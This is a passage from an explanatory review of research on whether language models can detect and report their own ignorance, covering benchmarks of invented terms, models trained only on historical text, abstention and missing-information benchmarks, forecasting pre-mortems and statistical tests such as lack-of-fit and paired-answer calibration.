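Researchers have also asked models about concepts that don't exist. UnknownBench, an early collection of such questions from 2023, tested models that developers have since replaced. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled 62,411 made-up terms and names by splitting real ones into parts and recombining them. They discarded any combination that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The remaining ones include "entermolecule chemistry", "levamisole dermatitis" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

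Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters provided information about a made-up item 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A question about meaning assumes that the item exists, and the models often answered as if it did. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The models that declined most often on made-up items also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their success may come from a blanket caveat rather than from detecting that an item is made up. In wider tests that included newer closed models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, Jung and Gonen report that even frontier models didn't reliably decline, especially when the question assumed that the item existed.

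The scoring also penalizes a model that works out what a new term might mean. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading of a phrase that nobody seems to have used. A model that gives this reading instead of declining to answer gets the same mark as one that invents a discoverer and a date. A reasoner should build a meaning from familiar parts when it meets a constructible concept, as long as it makes clear that it is guessing.

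Current models still claim to recognise invented people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 5%. Claude also matched 66% of slightly altered names to the real person. That may be reasonable, since an altered name could be a spelling mistake, but it means that a model can mistake a new name for a similar one it knows.

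Made-up terms have no established meaning, so answering questions about them doesn't depend on any concept the model could have learned. Tests that use them are therefore closer to cases of missing information than of a missing concept.

### A model that knows only classical Chinese

It is hard to be sure which ideas were absent from a modern model's training data. Stating in the prompt that the year is 1900 doesn't solve this, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). The alternative is a historical language model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date. If the texts are dated correctly, everything invented later is missing from its training data.

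Researchers usually test these models by measuring surprise. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and these probabilities multiply to give a probability for a whole passage. The passage's surprise is

surprise in bits = −log₂ P(passage).

Perplexity expresses the average surprise per piece of text as a number of choices. A perplexity of 30 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely pieces.

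In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on classical Chinese, the literary language China used until the early twentieth century. They then prompted it about modern concepts, real history and invented history.

| Prompts | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classical Chinese | 229 |
| Modern concepts in classical style | 570 |
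| Real historical events | 31 |
| Invented events | 75 |
| Real events with an invented detail | 133 |

Modern concepts were about 2.5 times as surprising as ordinary prompts, and invented history about 2.4 times as surprising as real history. In one prompt from the last row, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying. The prompts in that row were the most surprising of the historical ones, probably because the invented detail is unexpected after a familiar beginning.

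Invented events were still, on average, far less surprising than an ordinary prompt. A threshold of 229 would miss the average invented event, and a threshold of 50 would constantly flag ordinary text. Surprise is informative here only when compared with surprise on similar passages, which a user who asks one question doesn't supply.

Individual questions varied even more. "What is the internet?" had a perplexity of about 4,300, but a question about outer space, phrased in a traditional question-and-answer formula, had one of 29.5, slightly below the average for real history. Old-fashioned wording can keep perplexity low even when the idea is new.

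The model's answers showed no sign of the surprise. It continued the question about the internet with what reads like a government order about manufacturing, shipping goods and naval trials. Its answer about Bitcoin described the jades that nobles presented to the emperor, possibly because the Chinese word for Bitcoin ends in a character that classical texts use for ceremonial gifts. The model used an available familiar meaning, as with the word "Trademarks" in a contract.

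### Surprise is not a statement of ignorance

Chen and colleagues also counted phrases such as "this foolish minister does not know". The model used these less often in answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than to familiar ones (8.3%). In the old texts, officials often used such phrases out of courtesy before giving a detailed answer, so the model produced them when a question resembled those exchanges.

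The two percentages are averages over seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call the difference suggestive. They looked for a similar effect in four English and three Japanese models, but none used significantly more phrases of this kind on unfamiliar questions. The tests could have missed a modest increase because they had at most 30 questions per model and relied on keyword lists.

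The result makes sense because a base model only imitates where writers put "I don't know", and nothing in its training connects the phrase to the model's own surprise. The surprise exists anyway, because the model has to calculate probabilities to predict anything.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs explicit training to express ignorance. Their largest model had only 1.56 billion parameters, so much larger models might behave differently. But the conclusion fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that Gemma's base model had a familiarity signal before the chat model learned to decline. It also fits a 2022 experiment, cited by Chen and colleagues, in which Stephanie Lin and others trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. Its stated confidence was well calibrated, and remained moderately so on new kinds of question.

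The prompts about modern concepts come closer to testing for a missing concept than most tests do. Someone could presumably explain a telephone in classical Chinese, though such a small model might not be able to use the explanation. Chen and colleagues gave it only the name. The invented history tested missing information at most, since emperors, wars and examinations were all familiar concepts.

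### A computer in 1875

In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875 and prompted it with the names of later inventions. It responded to "computer" with "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus" and to "internet" with "the sea, and the sea is its great enemy".

Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret the "hypertrophied lung" as a historically plausible analogy. They suggest that the model went from "computer" to calculation, then to medical statistics, then to diseased lungs, but they didn't examine its internal state to see whether any of these steps took place. Medical texts made up 7% of the training documents, and a weak model may produce medical text in response to almost any unusual word. A fairer test would include nonsense words to check whether "computer" leads to lungs more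 often than they do.

Independent tests suggest that the model is weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested a version of it on everyday common sense with four options per question. It scored 25.9%, where guessing would give 25%, although the questions were in modern English. It also couldn't give both the year and one further fact for any of 394 events from before its cutoff. Since the model can't describe its own period, we can't learn much from its failure to describe a later one.

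### Surprise after the cutoff

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English texts dated 1700 to 1913. They measured how surprising descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025 were to it and several other historical models. They report this in bits per byte, which is the total surprise divided by the description's length in bytes, where a byte is roughly one letter.

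Another of these models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). GPT-1900 is a smaller model whose training text was meant to stop at 1900. In the table, an event counts as recalled if the model's answer included any correct information that wasn't in the question. Where a model has a version trained to answer questions, the recall figures are for that version.

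| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, earlier events | Bits per byte, later events | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Every model assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after its cutoff. For TypewriterLM the difference is 0.37 bits per byte, or 37 bits for a description of 100 letters, which makes it over 100 billion times less probable. A modern model's probabilities stayed roughly flat across the decades, so the later descriptions weren't simply harder to predict. Levine and colleagues found a similar drop with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's probabilities fell for events after 1930, especially those in the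 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This rise doesn't necessarily come from new concepts. Luo and colleagues' measure included the year of each event, and a date such as 1964 is unusual in old text. Many later events, such as an election or the founding of a country, also involve only concepts that a reader in 1913 would have understood, so the model lacked only information about them.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) found that a model's surprise at historical events depended on how well its sources covered the period, and didn't mark a single year at which its knowledge stopped. Liu trained a classical Chinese model on books selected as written before 1840 and tested it on official annals compiled much later. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. But this relative surprise was lowest for events of the 1770s and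 climbed almost steadily from there. The court chronicles that supply much of the training text on this era end in 1820. When Liu added later chronicles to the training text of a smaller model, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16, and the surprise of the two versions diverged from the 1820s, where the added chronicles begin.

Luo and colleagues asked the models directly whether they knew about each event. But they scored only whether an answer contained true information, so an honest "no" and an invented story both counted as failures. Their results therefore can't show whether the models said so when they didn't know about an event.

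### Leaks from the future

It is difficult to keep newer text out of historical training data. TypewriterLM's data was meant to end in 1913, but the model correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. An earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues found probable sources for both in long-running series, which had passed their filter because it used the year a series began. One of these series, the journal of the US House of Representatives, began in 1789.

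Talkie has similar leaks. An earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used recent Claude models to train talkie to converse, so the way it answers, including any admission of ignorance, may not come from the old texts.

The recall figures in the table suggest that such leaks are rare. They are less conclusive for the weaker models, which fail to recall most of the earlier facts and may likewise hold later ones that they can't recall.

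It is less certain which ideas were absent from the training data of Chen and colleagues' classical Chinese model. Liu points out that they removed Latin letters and Arabic numerals but didn't date the books. The training data for Liu's own first model came partly from the same collection and contained thousands of references to late nineteenth-century reigns. Given an old term for a train, that model continued with "what is now called a train". Bitcoin is very unlikely to appear in such books, but older inventions might.

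### A question in old words

In all of these tests, the prompt names or describes the new thing, as a question about a "dorn" does. Kelvin's question about how long the Sun had shone did not mention the concept he lacked. Its terms were all common in 1875, and so was the answer that gravity supplied the heat. A model trained on text from that period would probably assign a high likelihood to both the question and its own wrong answer, and it would treat the Sun as a familiar name.

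A harder test would use a question worded in terms familiar from the model's training, but whose answer needs an idea absent from it. The test would check whether the model's uncertainty rises or its output indicates that something is missing. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on a historical language model.

The closest attempt is a version of GPT-1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how its developer trained it to work out why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain observations such as radioactive decay. But the prompt supplies the conflicting evidence, which puts the model in Chamberlin's position rather than Kelvin's. The training also doesn't show whether the model would have noticed a failure unprompted, or whether it would now find fault with physics that works.

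Other researchers ask whether a model can come up with the missing idea. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether historical models can arrive at inventions from after their cutoff, such as the helicopter. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn famous discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms that would give away the answer. But a present-day model has probably learned the solutions already, so a correct answer may only show that it recognised the puzzle.

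Some evidence suggests that a historical model can use a new idea once it has examples. After seeing a few short programs in the prompt, talkie could write very simple ones in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. In one case, the prompt included code that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Talkie had modest success with this constructible concept, but the test didn't measure whether it can recognize when it needs help.

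Training text from after the cutoff would matter more in the harder test, because a single later page on nuclear energy could reveal the answer. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and the version trained on contradictions appears to be built on that model. Even with perfectly dated text, a model trained on everything up to 1900 might warn of unrecognised sources of heat only by repeating Chamberlin, who published his doubts about the Sun in 1899.

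## Can language models say what kind of ignorance they have?

When a model answers "I don't know", the user's next step depends on the reason. If the question was unclear, they should rephrase it. If the model lacked a fact, they can look it up, and if it lacked an idea, someone has to explain the idea. A confidence score can't distinguish these cases because it is a single number. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared methods of scoring uncertainty on questions where they had controlled its cause, such as ambiguity or a gap in the model's knowledge. No method worked reliably for every cause. A language model can also give its reason in words, and researchers have checked how often that reason is right.

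### Questions that nobody can answer

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test for which crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions with no definite answer and explained why each had none. The questions fall into six categories: the future, unsolved problems, matters of opinion, false assumptions, hypothetical events, and questions too vague to answer, such as "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" The researchers added a similar number of answerable questions and called the collection Known-Unknown Questions.

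They then trained small Llama 2 models either to answer a question or to explain why it might have no known answer. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that really had no answer) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model flagged):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Training raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter chat model from 0.55 to 0.79, slightly above GPT-4's 0.76. The 7-billion-parameter chat model stayed at 0.74. On a separate collection of unanswerable questions, the larger model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.74, so it had learned something more general than the training examples. Training also made the models slightly worse at answering ordinary questions.

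Half of the questions had no answer, so a model that flagged every question as unanswerable would have had an F1 score of 0.67. That baseline is well above the 13-billion-parameter model's score before training.

People had already recognised all of these questions as unanswerable. Answering a question about a physics theory that explains everything may need a concept nobody has, but even this question appears in training text next to statements that physicists haven't found such a theory. A model can repeat those statements without detecting any gap of its own. Amayuelas and colleagues mentioned unknown unknowns, with the example of how gravity works before anyone had discovered it, but they didn't test any. In most of their categories, someone could easily name what was missing, such as which watermelon the user meant, so these questions mainly test how models handle missing information.

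### Is the question unclear, or is it too hard?

The label "unsolved problem" describes the question, so it is the same for every model. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, asked instead why a particular model couldn't answer. After reasoning step by step, the model could give an answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or left out something essential, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question had one right answer that the model couldn't find. They counted a wrong answer to an answerable question as a failure by the model to report its own limits.

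The test has over 3,500 questions from six collections. Some knowledge questions would normally need a web search, which the models did not have, and others had no objective answer, such as what people who are born deaf hear when they think. The maths questions were Olympiad problems and easier problems with a necessary condition removed.

The table gives F1 scores (%) for six of the 18 models. Ren and colleagues gave equal weight to the unanswerable questions and to the answerable ones that the model got wrong. The first row shows the score for always replying "Data Uncertain".

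| Model | Knowledge, "Data Uncertain" | Knowledge, "Model Uncertain" | Maths, "Data Uncertain" | Maths, "Model Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Data Uncertain" | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, without long reasoning | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
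| Qwen3-235B, with long reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at recognising flawed questions but much worse at reporting their own limits. The first row suggests that this overstates how well some models recognise flawed questions, since their "Data Uncertain" scores are hardly better than those of a program that ignores the question. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 80 on both maths labels, which a model couldn't do by always choosing the same label. Some models can therefore tell these two causes apart, at least in maths.

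The two versions of Qwen3-235B solved about the same share of the Olympiad problems, 79% and 80%, but the reasoning version never correctly replied "Model Uncertain" to a problem it failed to solve. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning teaches a model to treat every problem as solvable, so that when it fails, it attributes the failure to the problem, but they didn't test this explanation.

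Models mistook missing information in a question for their own inability to answer, and also made the reverse mistake. One problem compared how much chocolate Marissa and Ruiz make without giving either amount, and models replied that they couldn't work out the amounts. Another question was which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague.

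The form of the question can also change the reason a model gives. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option made models decline problems they could solve, and that the reasons they gave could fail to match their abilities.

Training helped here too. Ren and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for right answers and right labels on 5,000 maths problems, some of which they had made too hard or left incomplete. The model's accuracy hardly changed, but its "Model Uncertain" score rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on maths and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge questions, even though it hadn't trained on any knowledge questions.

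Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise a missing concept, because "Model Uncertain" covers facts it never learned, calculations too long for it and ideas it doesn't have. The knowledge questions test missing information. Some of the Olympiad problems may depend on a constructible concept, such as a trick a teacher could explain, but Ren and colleagues didn't check whether an explanation would help.

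### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, all of which a model shouldn't answer directly. Some lack a necessary detail, like the dog's weight. Others involve unclear requests, false assumptions, matters of opinion, recent events or problems with no known answer.

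The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model held back. For the 2024 models tested, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters did hardly better than one with 8 billion. Two models trained for reasoning held back 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science.

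Kirichenko and colleagues counted a caveat as holding back, so a model could get perfect recall by adding a caveat to every answer. They also measured precision and found it generally high, which suggests the models weren't doing this.

Newer models still answer many questions they should decline. *TIAR* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on parts of the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 declined 96% of the questions with no known answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all of them. They declined only 68% and 62% of the maths problems with missing information, although neither declined a solvable problem in that set. On questions with false assumptions, the rates were 59% and 56%.

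A model may notice that information is missing and still give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then answered anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between noticing and abstaining but didn't close it. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it in their answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used such a signal to decide when a model should ask for clarification, which worked nearly as well as telling the system which requests were incomplete.

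In the dog example, the model has the concept of weight and could request the dog's weight. Most of the benchmark's other gaps are similar, so this benchmark, too, mainly tests missing information.

### Which piece is missing?

A model that notices a gap may still not know what would fill it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this with problems that become solvable once the model learns one more fact. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If y is the number left, x₀ the number at the start and x₁ the number eaten, then

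y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1.

The models had to choose the right question from a list. Asking for x₀ is enough to solve the problem, but asking for x₁ doesn't help.

Among models from 2024 and early 2025, the best chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school maths. The best score was 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on planning problems about stacking blocks. The harder puzzles had dozens of variables, but a simple search program could solve nearly all of them in ten steps or fewer.

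Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain the low scores. When Li, Kim and Wang counted only the logic puzzles that a model could solve once it had all the facts, its score for choosing the right question barely changed. On the planning problems, the same restriction raised most scores.

They also let models reply "not sure" to a mixture of complete and incomplete problems. About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but without step-by-step reasoning GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. The ability to recognise that something was missing was only weakly correlated with the ability to identify what it was, at about 0.1 for logic and planning and under 0.3 for maths.

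The list always included the missing item, in words the model understood. The test therefore covers an easy case of missing information rather than a missing concept, because a model that lacked the concept would have no such list to choose from.

### When the right option is gone

Kadavath and colleagues' models had trouble with "none of the above" questions. A simple example from *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) asks for 2 + 2 and offers 3, 5, 6 and "none of the above". A model that can add knows enough to reject the three numbers. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that every model it tested except GPT-4o and its smaller version still consistently failed to choose "none of the above" when it replaced the right answer.

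*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version of the test, run on recent models. It used 194 questions about findings from Arctic research, each with four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". Each question was asked in two versions, one with the right answer listed and one with a wrong answer in its place. The last column below, calculated from the paper's results, shows how often a model was right when the right answer was listed and it chose to answer.

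| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Removing the right answer made the eight models abstain only 5 percentage points more often on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable.

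Wilcox and colleagues count it as a mistake to abstain when the right answer is listed. But a model that doesn't know an obscure finding has good reason to abstain whether or not the answer is listed. Astra's 92% suggests that it abstained mostly when it didn't know, which is useful behaviour in cases of ordinary doubt.

Astra was much less sensitive to the missing option. It chose the right answer on about 34% of the questions when that answer was listed. If it had abstained on all of these questions once the right answer was removed, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 percentage points, but it rose by 11. On many of them it apparently switched to a wrong answer. It may have chosen the right answer earlier because it rated the other options as less plausible, without being able to produce the answer itself.

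Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the answers may be wrong. The option to abstain also didn't separate "I don't know" from "the right answer isn't here". All of these tests concern missing information, because a person could have told the model the removed answer.

### Forecasters that ask why they might be wrong

A forecaster can also look for gaps before answering. In a pre-mortem, it imagines that its forecast has turned out wrong and asks why. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) studied this habit at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. They gave AI agents 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, along with web pages saved before the outcomes were known, and scored the forecasts by average squared error. Lower scores are better, and always answering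 50% would score 0.25.

FutureSearch's agent scored 0.119 on the questions in this comparison, and the best ordinary agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.130. Another model read each agent's written explanations and ranked ten forecasting habits by prominence. The pre-mortem was among the top three in 37.8% of the explanations from FutureSearch's agent, compared with 9.5% for Opus 4.6, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

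FutureSearch says in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* that it doesn't know whether the habit made the forecasts better. Its agent could have done better for other reasons, because FutureSearch also lists averaging several runs and correcting forecasts with past results as ways to improve accuracy. Just averaging four ordinary agents' forecasts gave a score of 0.125. A prominent pre-mortem may also partly reflect the layout FutureSearch designed for its agent's explanations, which includes a section on the strongest arguments for "no".

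The closest thing to an experiment gave mixed results. Adding a set of forecasting tips left Opus 4.6's score unchanged at 0.131 when it did its own research, but improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.141 to 0.129 when it worked from research summaries. Neither comparison isolated the effect of the pre-mortem. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes controlled comparisons of models and of the software that runs them, but none of the pre-mortem. A proper test would run the same agent on the same questions with and without it.

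Liptay and colleagues describe two of the other habits as dealing with "unknown unknowns", but FutureSearch's examples are possibilities the agent could already describe. One is that the tennis player Iga Świątek might enter an extra tournament at the last minute, win it and finish the year ranked first. Human experts reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. Often the model had misjudged whether leaders would do what they said. A pre-mortem might help a forecaster give more weight to possibilities it can already describe, as a reminder would have helped the mechanics with their incomplete list of faults. This kind of ignorance is closest to missing information, and the study didn't test whether a pre-mortem can reveal a missing concept.

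### When a warning tells the reader nothing

If a model adds a caveat such as "there may be factors I have not considered" to every answer, the caveat doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. "This depends on how the contract defines Trademarks" is more useful because it applies to few answers and readers can look up the definition.

A warning doesn't have to appear on every answer to be empty. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers depend on a concept the model lacks, and the model puts a warning on 60% of those and on 60% of the others. The share that depends on a missing concept is then

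with a warning: 120 / (120 + 480) = 20%

without a warning: 80 / (80 + 320) = 20%.

Astra's abstentions on the Arctic questions were a little more informative than this. If half of the questions were missing their right answer, the chance that a question was missing its right answer would be 54% when Astra abstained and 41% when it answered.

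## Can the difference be measured?

Wilcox and colleagues could calculate how informative Astra's abstentions were because they had removed the right answers themselves. Researchers also need a way to tell, from outside the model, which answers depend on a missing concept. They can repeat an observation, collect a second answer to the same question, consult a stronger model, explain the concept or examine the model's internal state.

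### Repeated observations

Suppose someone measures y twice at each of three values of x. They get 1 and 1.2 at x = 1, 4 and 4.2 at x = 2, and 1 and 1.2 at x = 3. The best-fitting straight line is flat, at y = 2.1, and misses every measurement by roughly 1 or 2. Either a straight line is the wrong shape or the measurements are very noisy.

The repeats settle this, because two measurements at the same x can differ only through noise, whatever the true curve is. The lack-of-fit test compares that noise with the line's errors. The averages at the three values of x are 1.1, 4.1 and 1.1, and each measurement is 0.1 from its average, so

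pure error = 6 · 0.1² = 0.06

lack of fit = 2 · (1.1 − 2.1)² + 2 · (4.1 − 2.1)² + 2 · (1.1 − 2.1)² = 12.

Each sum is then divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences in it. Three averages minus the line's two parameters leave 1, and six measurements minus three averages leave 3. The ratio is

F = (12 / 1) / (0.06 / 3) = 600.

The straight line is wrong, because if it were right and the noise followed a bell curve, F would exceed 10 only about 5% of the time and 600 only about 0.015% of the time.

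This test would have been impossible with only one measurement at each x. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, gives this as the main reason to repeat measurements when designing an experiment.

The test can be run without guessing what the line leaves out, but it doesn't identify what is missing. The curve y = −3x² + 12x − 7.9 passes through all three averages. So does a flat line at 1.1 plus the effect of a hidden switch that adds 3 and was on only at x = 2, and F is 600 whichever explanation is correct.

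The test can also miss a hidden factor completely. Suppose the switch had been on for one of the two measurements at each x, giving readings of 1 and 4 every time. A flat line at 2.5 would pass through every average, F would be zero, and the switch's whole effect would count as noise. The same happens with the second lamp program, because its switch moves independently of the date and the temperature. A mistake in how a model uses its inputs is closest to a constructible concept, since someone can add the missing term. The test can find that kind of mistake, but not an unrepresentable factor that varies independently of the inputs.

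Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* applies the test to 11 records of how many new accounts customers opened at six minimum deposit sizes. F is 14.8, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time if a straight line were right. The test needs repeated inputs, which are harder to find when a model has more input variables, and a language model's input may be several pages of text that nobody will submit again.

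A posterior predictive check doesn't need exact repeats. The researcher draws parameters from the fitted model's posterior distribution, simulates a dataset as large as the real one, calculates a statistic from it, and repeats this many times. If the real statistic lies far from the simulated ones, the model fails to capture some feature of the data. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a check with 2,000 simulated datasets for each group. The check counts a statistic, such as the average payoff, as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated values are within 0.05 of the real one.

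The gambler with two wrong hypotheses about a coin could run such a check on her 50 heads in 100 tosses. Almost all her simulations would use a 0.6 chance of heads, and only about 3% would produce 50 heads or fewer.

But the check can detect only what its statistic measures. A coin that strictly alternated between heads and tails would produce 50 heads in 100 tosses, the same as a fair coin's average. Counting the changes from one toss to the next would expose it, because there would be 99 instead of about 50. For the second lamp program, the revealing statistic is how often the lamp and the switch agree, and calculating that requires a record of the switch.

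*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) adapts these checks to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The model generates new data, and a formula compares how well the generated and real data fit. The comparison can show that a set of examples doesn't suit the model, but a user with one question and no known answers has no real data to compare with the generated data.

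### Two answers to the same question

The two lamp forecasters become easy to distinguish if someone can observe each outcome twice with any hidden factor held fixed. Two tosses of the coin agree half the time. Two looks at the second lamp, before anybody moves the switch, always agree. The chance that both observations show a lit lamp, minus the chance expected if they were independent, is

coin: ¼ − ½ · ½ = 0

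hidden switch: ½ − ½ · ½ = ¼.

In general, this difference is the variance of the true probability among cases to which the model assigns the same probability. If the model assigns 50%, the variance is zero when the true probability is 50% in every case, and positive when the true probability varies between cases and only averages 50%.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a way to train models. The model learns from pairs of independent answers to the same question. It predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If it already has the right probabilities, seeing one answer won't help it predict the other. They measure how much it helps with

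confidence = P(answer) / P(same answer again, after seeing it once).

The confidence is ½ / ½ = 1 for the coin and ½ / 1 = 0.5 for the lamp with the switch. If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the rate at which it gives answers that its source would never give is at most one minus its average confidence.

In one test, networks predicted what share of human annotators would choose each label for a small picture. Johnson and colleagues made a harder version by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its average squared error with its actual error. SNGP is the distance-preserving method that performed relatively well in earlier tests.

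| Method | Standard pictures, estimated | Standard pictures, actual | Harder pictures, estimated | Harder pictures, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-network ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, single labels | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP, paired labels | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder pictures, but its estimate stayed the same. The two SNGP networks were about equally accurate, so the improvement in the last row comes from how the labels were used in training rather than a better classifier.

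Another experiment tested a small language model on the digits of π. Several true statements, such as "That's an even number", could be correct answers for the same digit, so a low probability for one of them didn't mean that the model hadn't learned the digit. The model had not learned digit 2,506, and its confidence that "That's an even number" was correct for it was 0.53, which is about right because half of all digits are even. Sorting answers by this confidence measure worked at least as well as the usual alternatives. However, some scores exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers scored 10,000 or more.

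In a third test, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who could always see an unsafe patch of ice, which the model could see only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept those that were safe wherever the patch might be. The score showed only that the experts' routes depended on something hidden from the model. The invariance argument implies that it couldn't have located the patch.

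The lake and digit tests involved missing information, since the models could use a patch's position or a digit once they had it. The picture test was closer to a test of constructible concepts, because the networks mainly needed better training. But the calculation is the same in every case. Two looks at the lamp will match whether the program has a concept of switches but hasn't been given today's position, or has no such concept.

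Pairs of answers also give only the average and the variance of the hidden probabilities. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number of answers per question. Its example is a set of X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Suppose the true probability is 25% for half of the scans and 75% for the rest, or else 0% for an eighth of them, 100% for another eighth and 50% for all the others. Two doctors would agree 62.5% of the time in either case. Four doctors would all agree 32% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second, so larger groups of answers can reveal more about the hidden probabilities, but only with a lot of data.

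The method needs two answers to the same question, so it can't be used for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers. The answers must also come from a source that has the missing concept. If a model had been trained on answers from pairs of physicists in 1862 who all attributed the Sun's heat to gravity, it could have predicted both answers perfectly, and the method would not have detected the missing concept.

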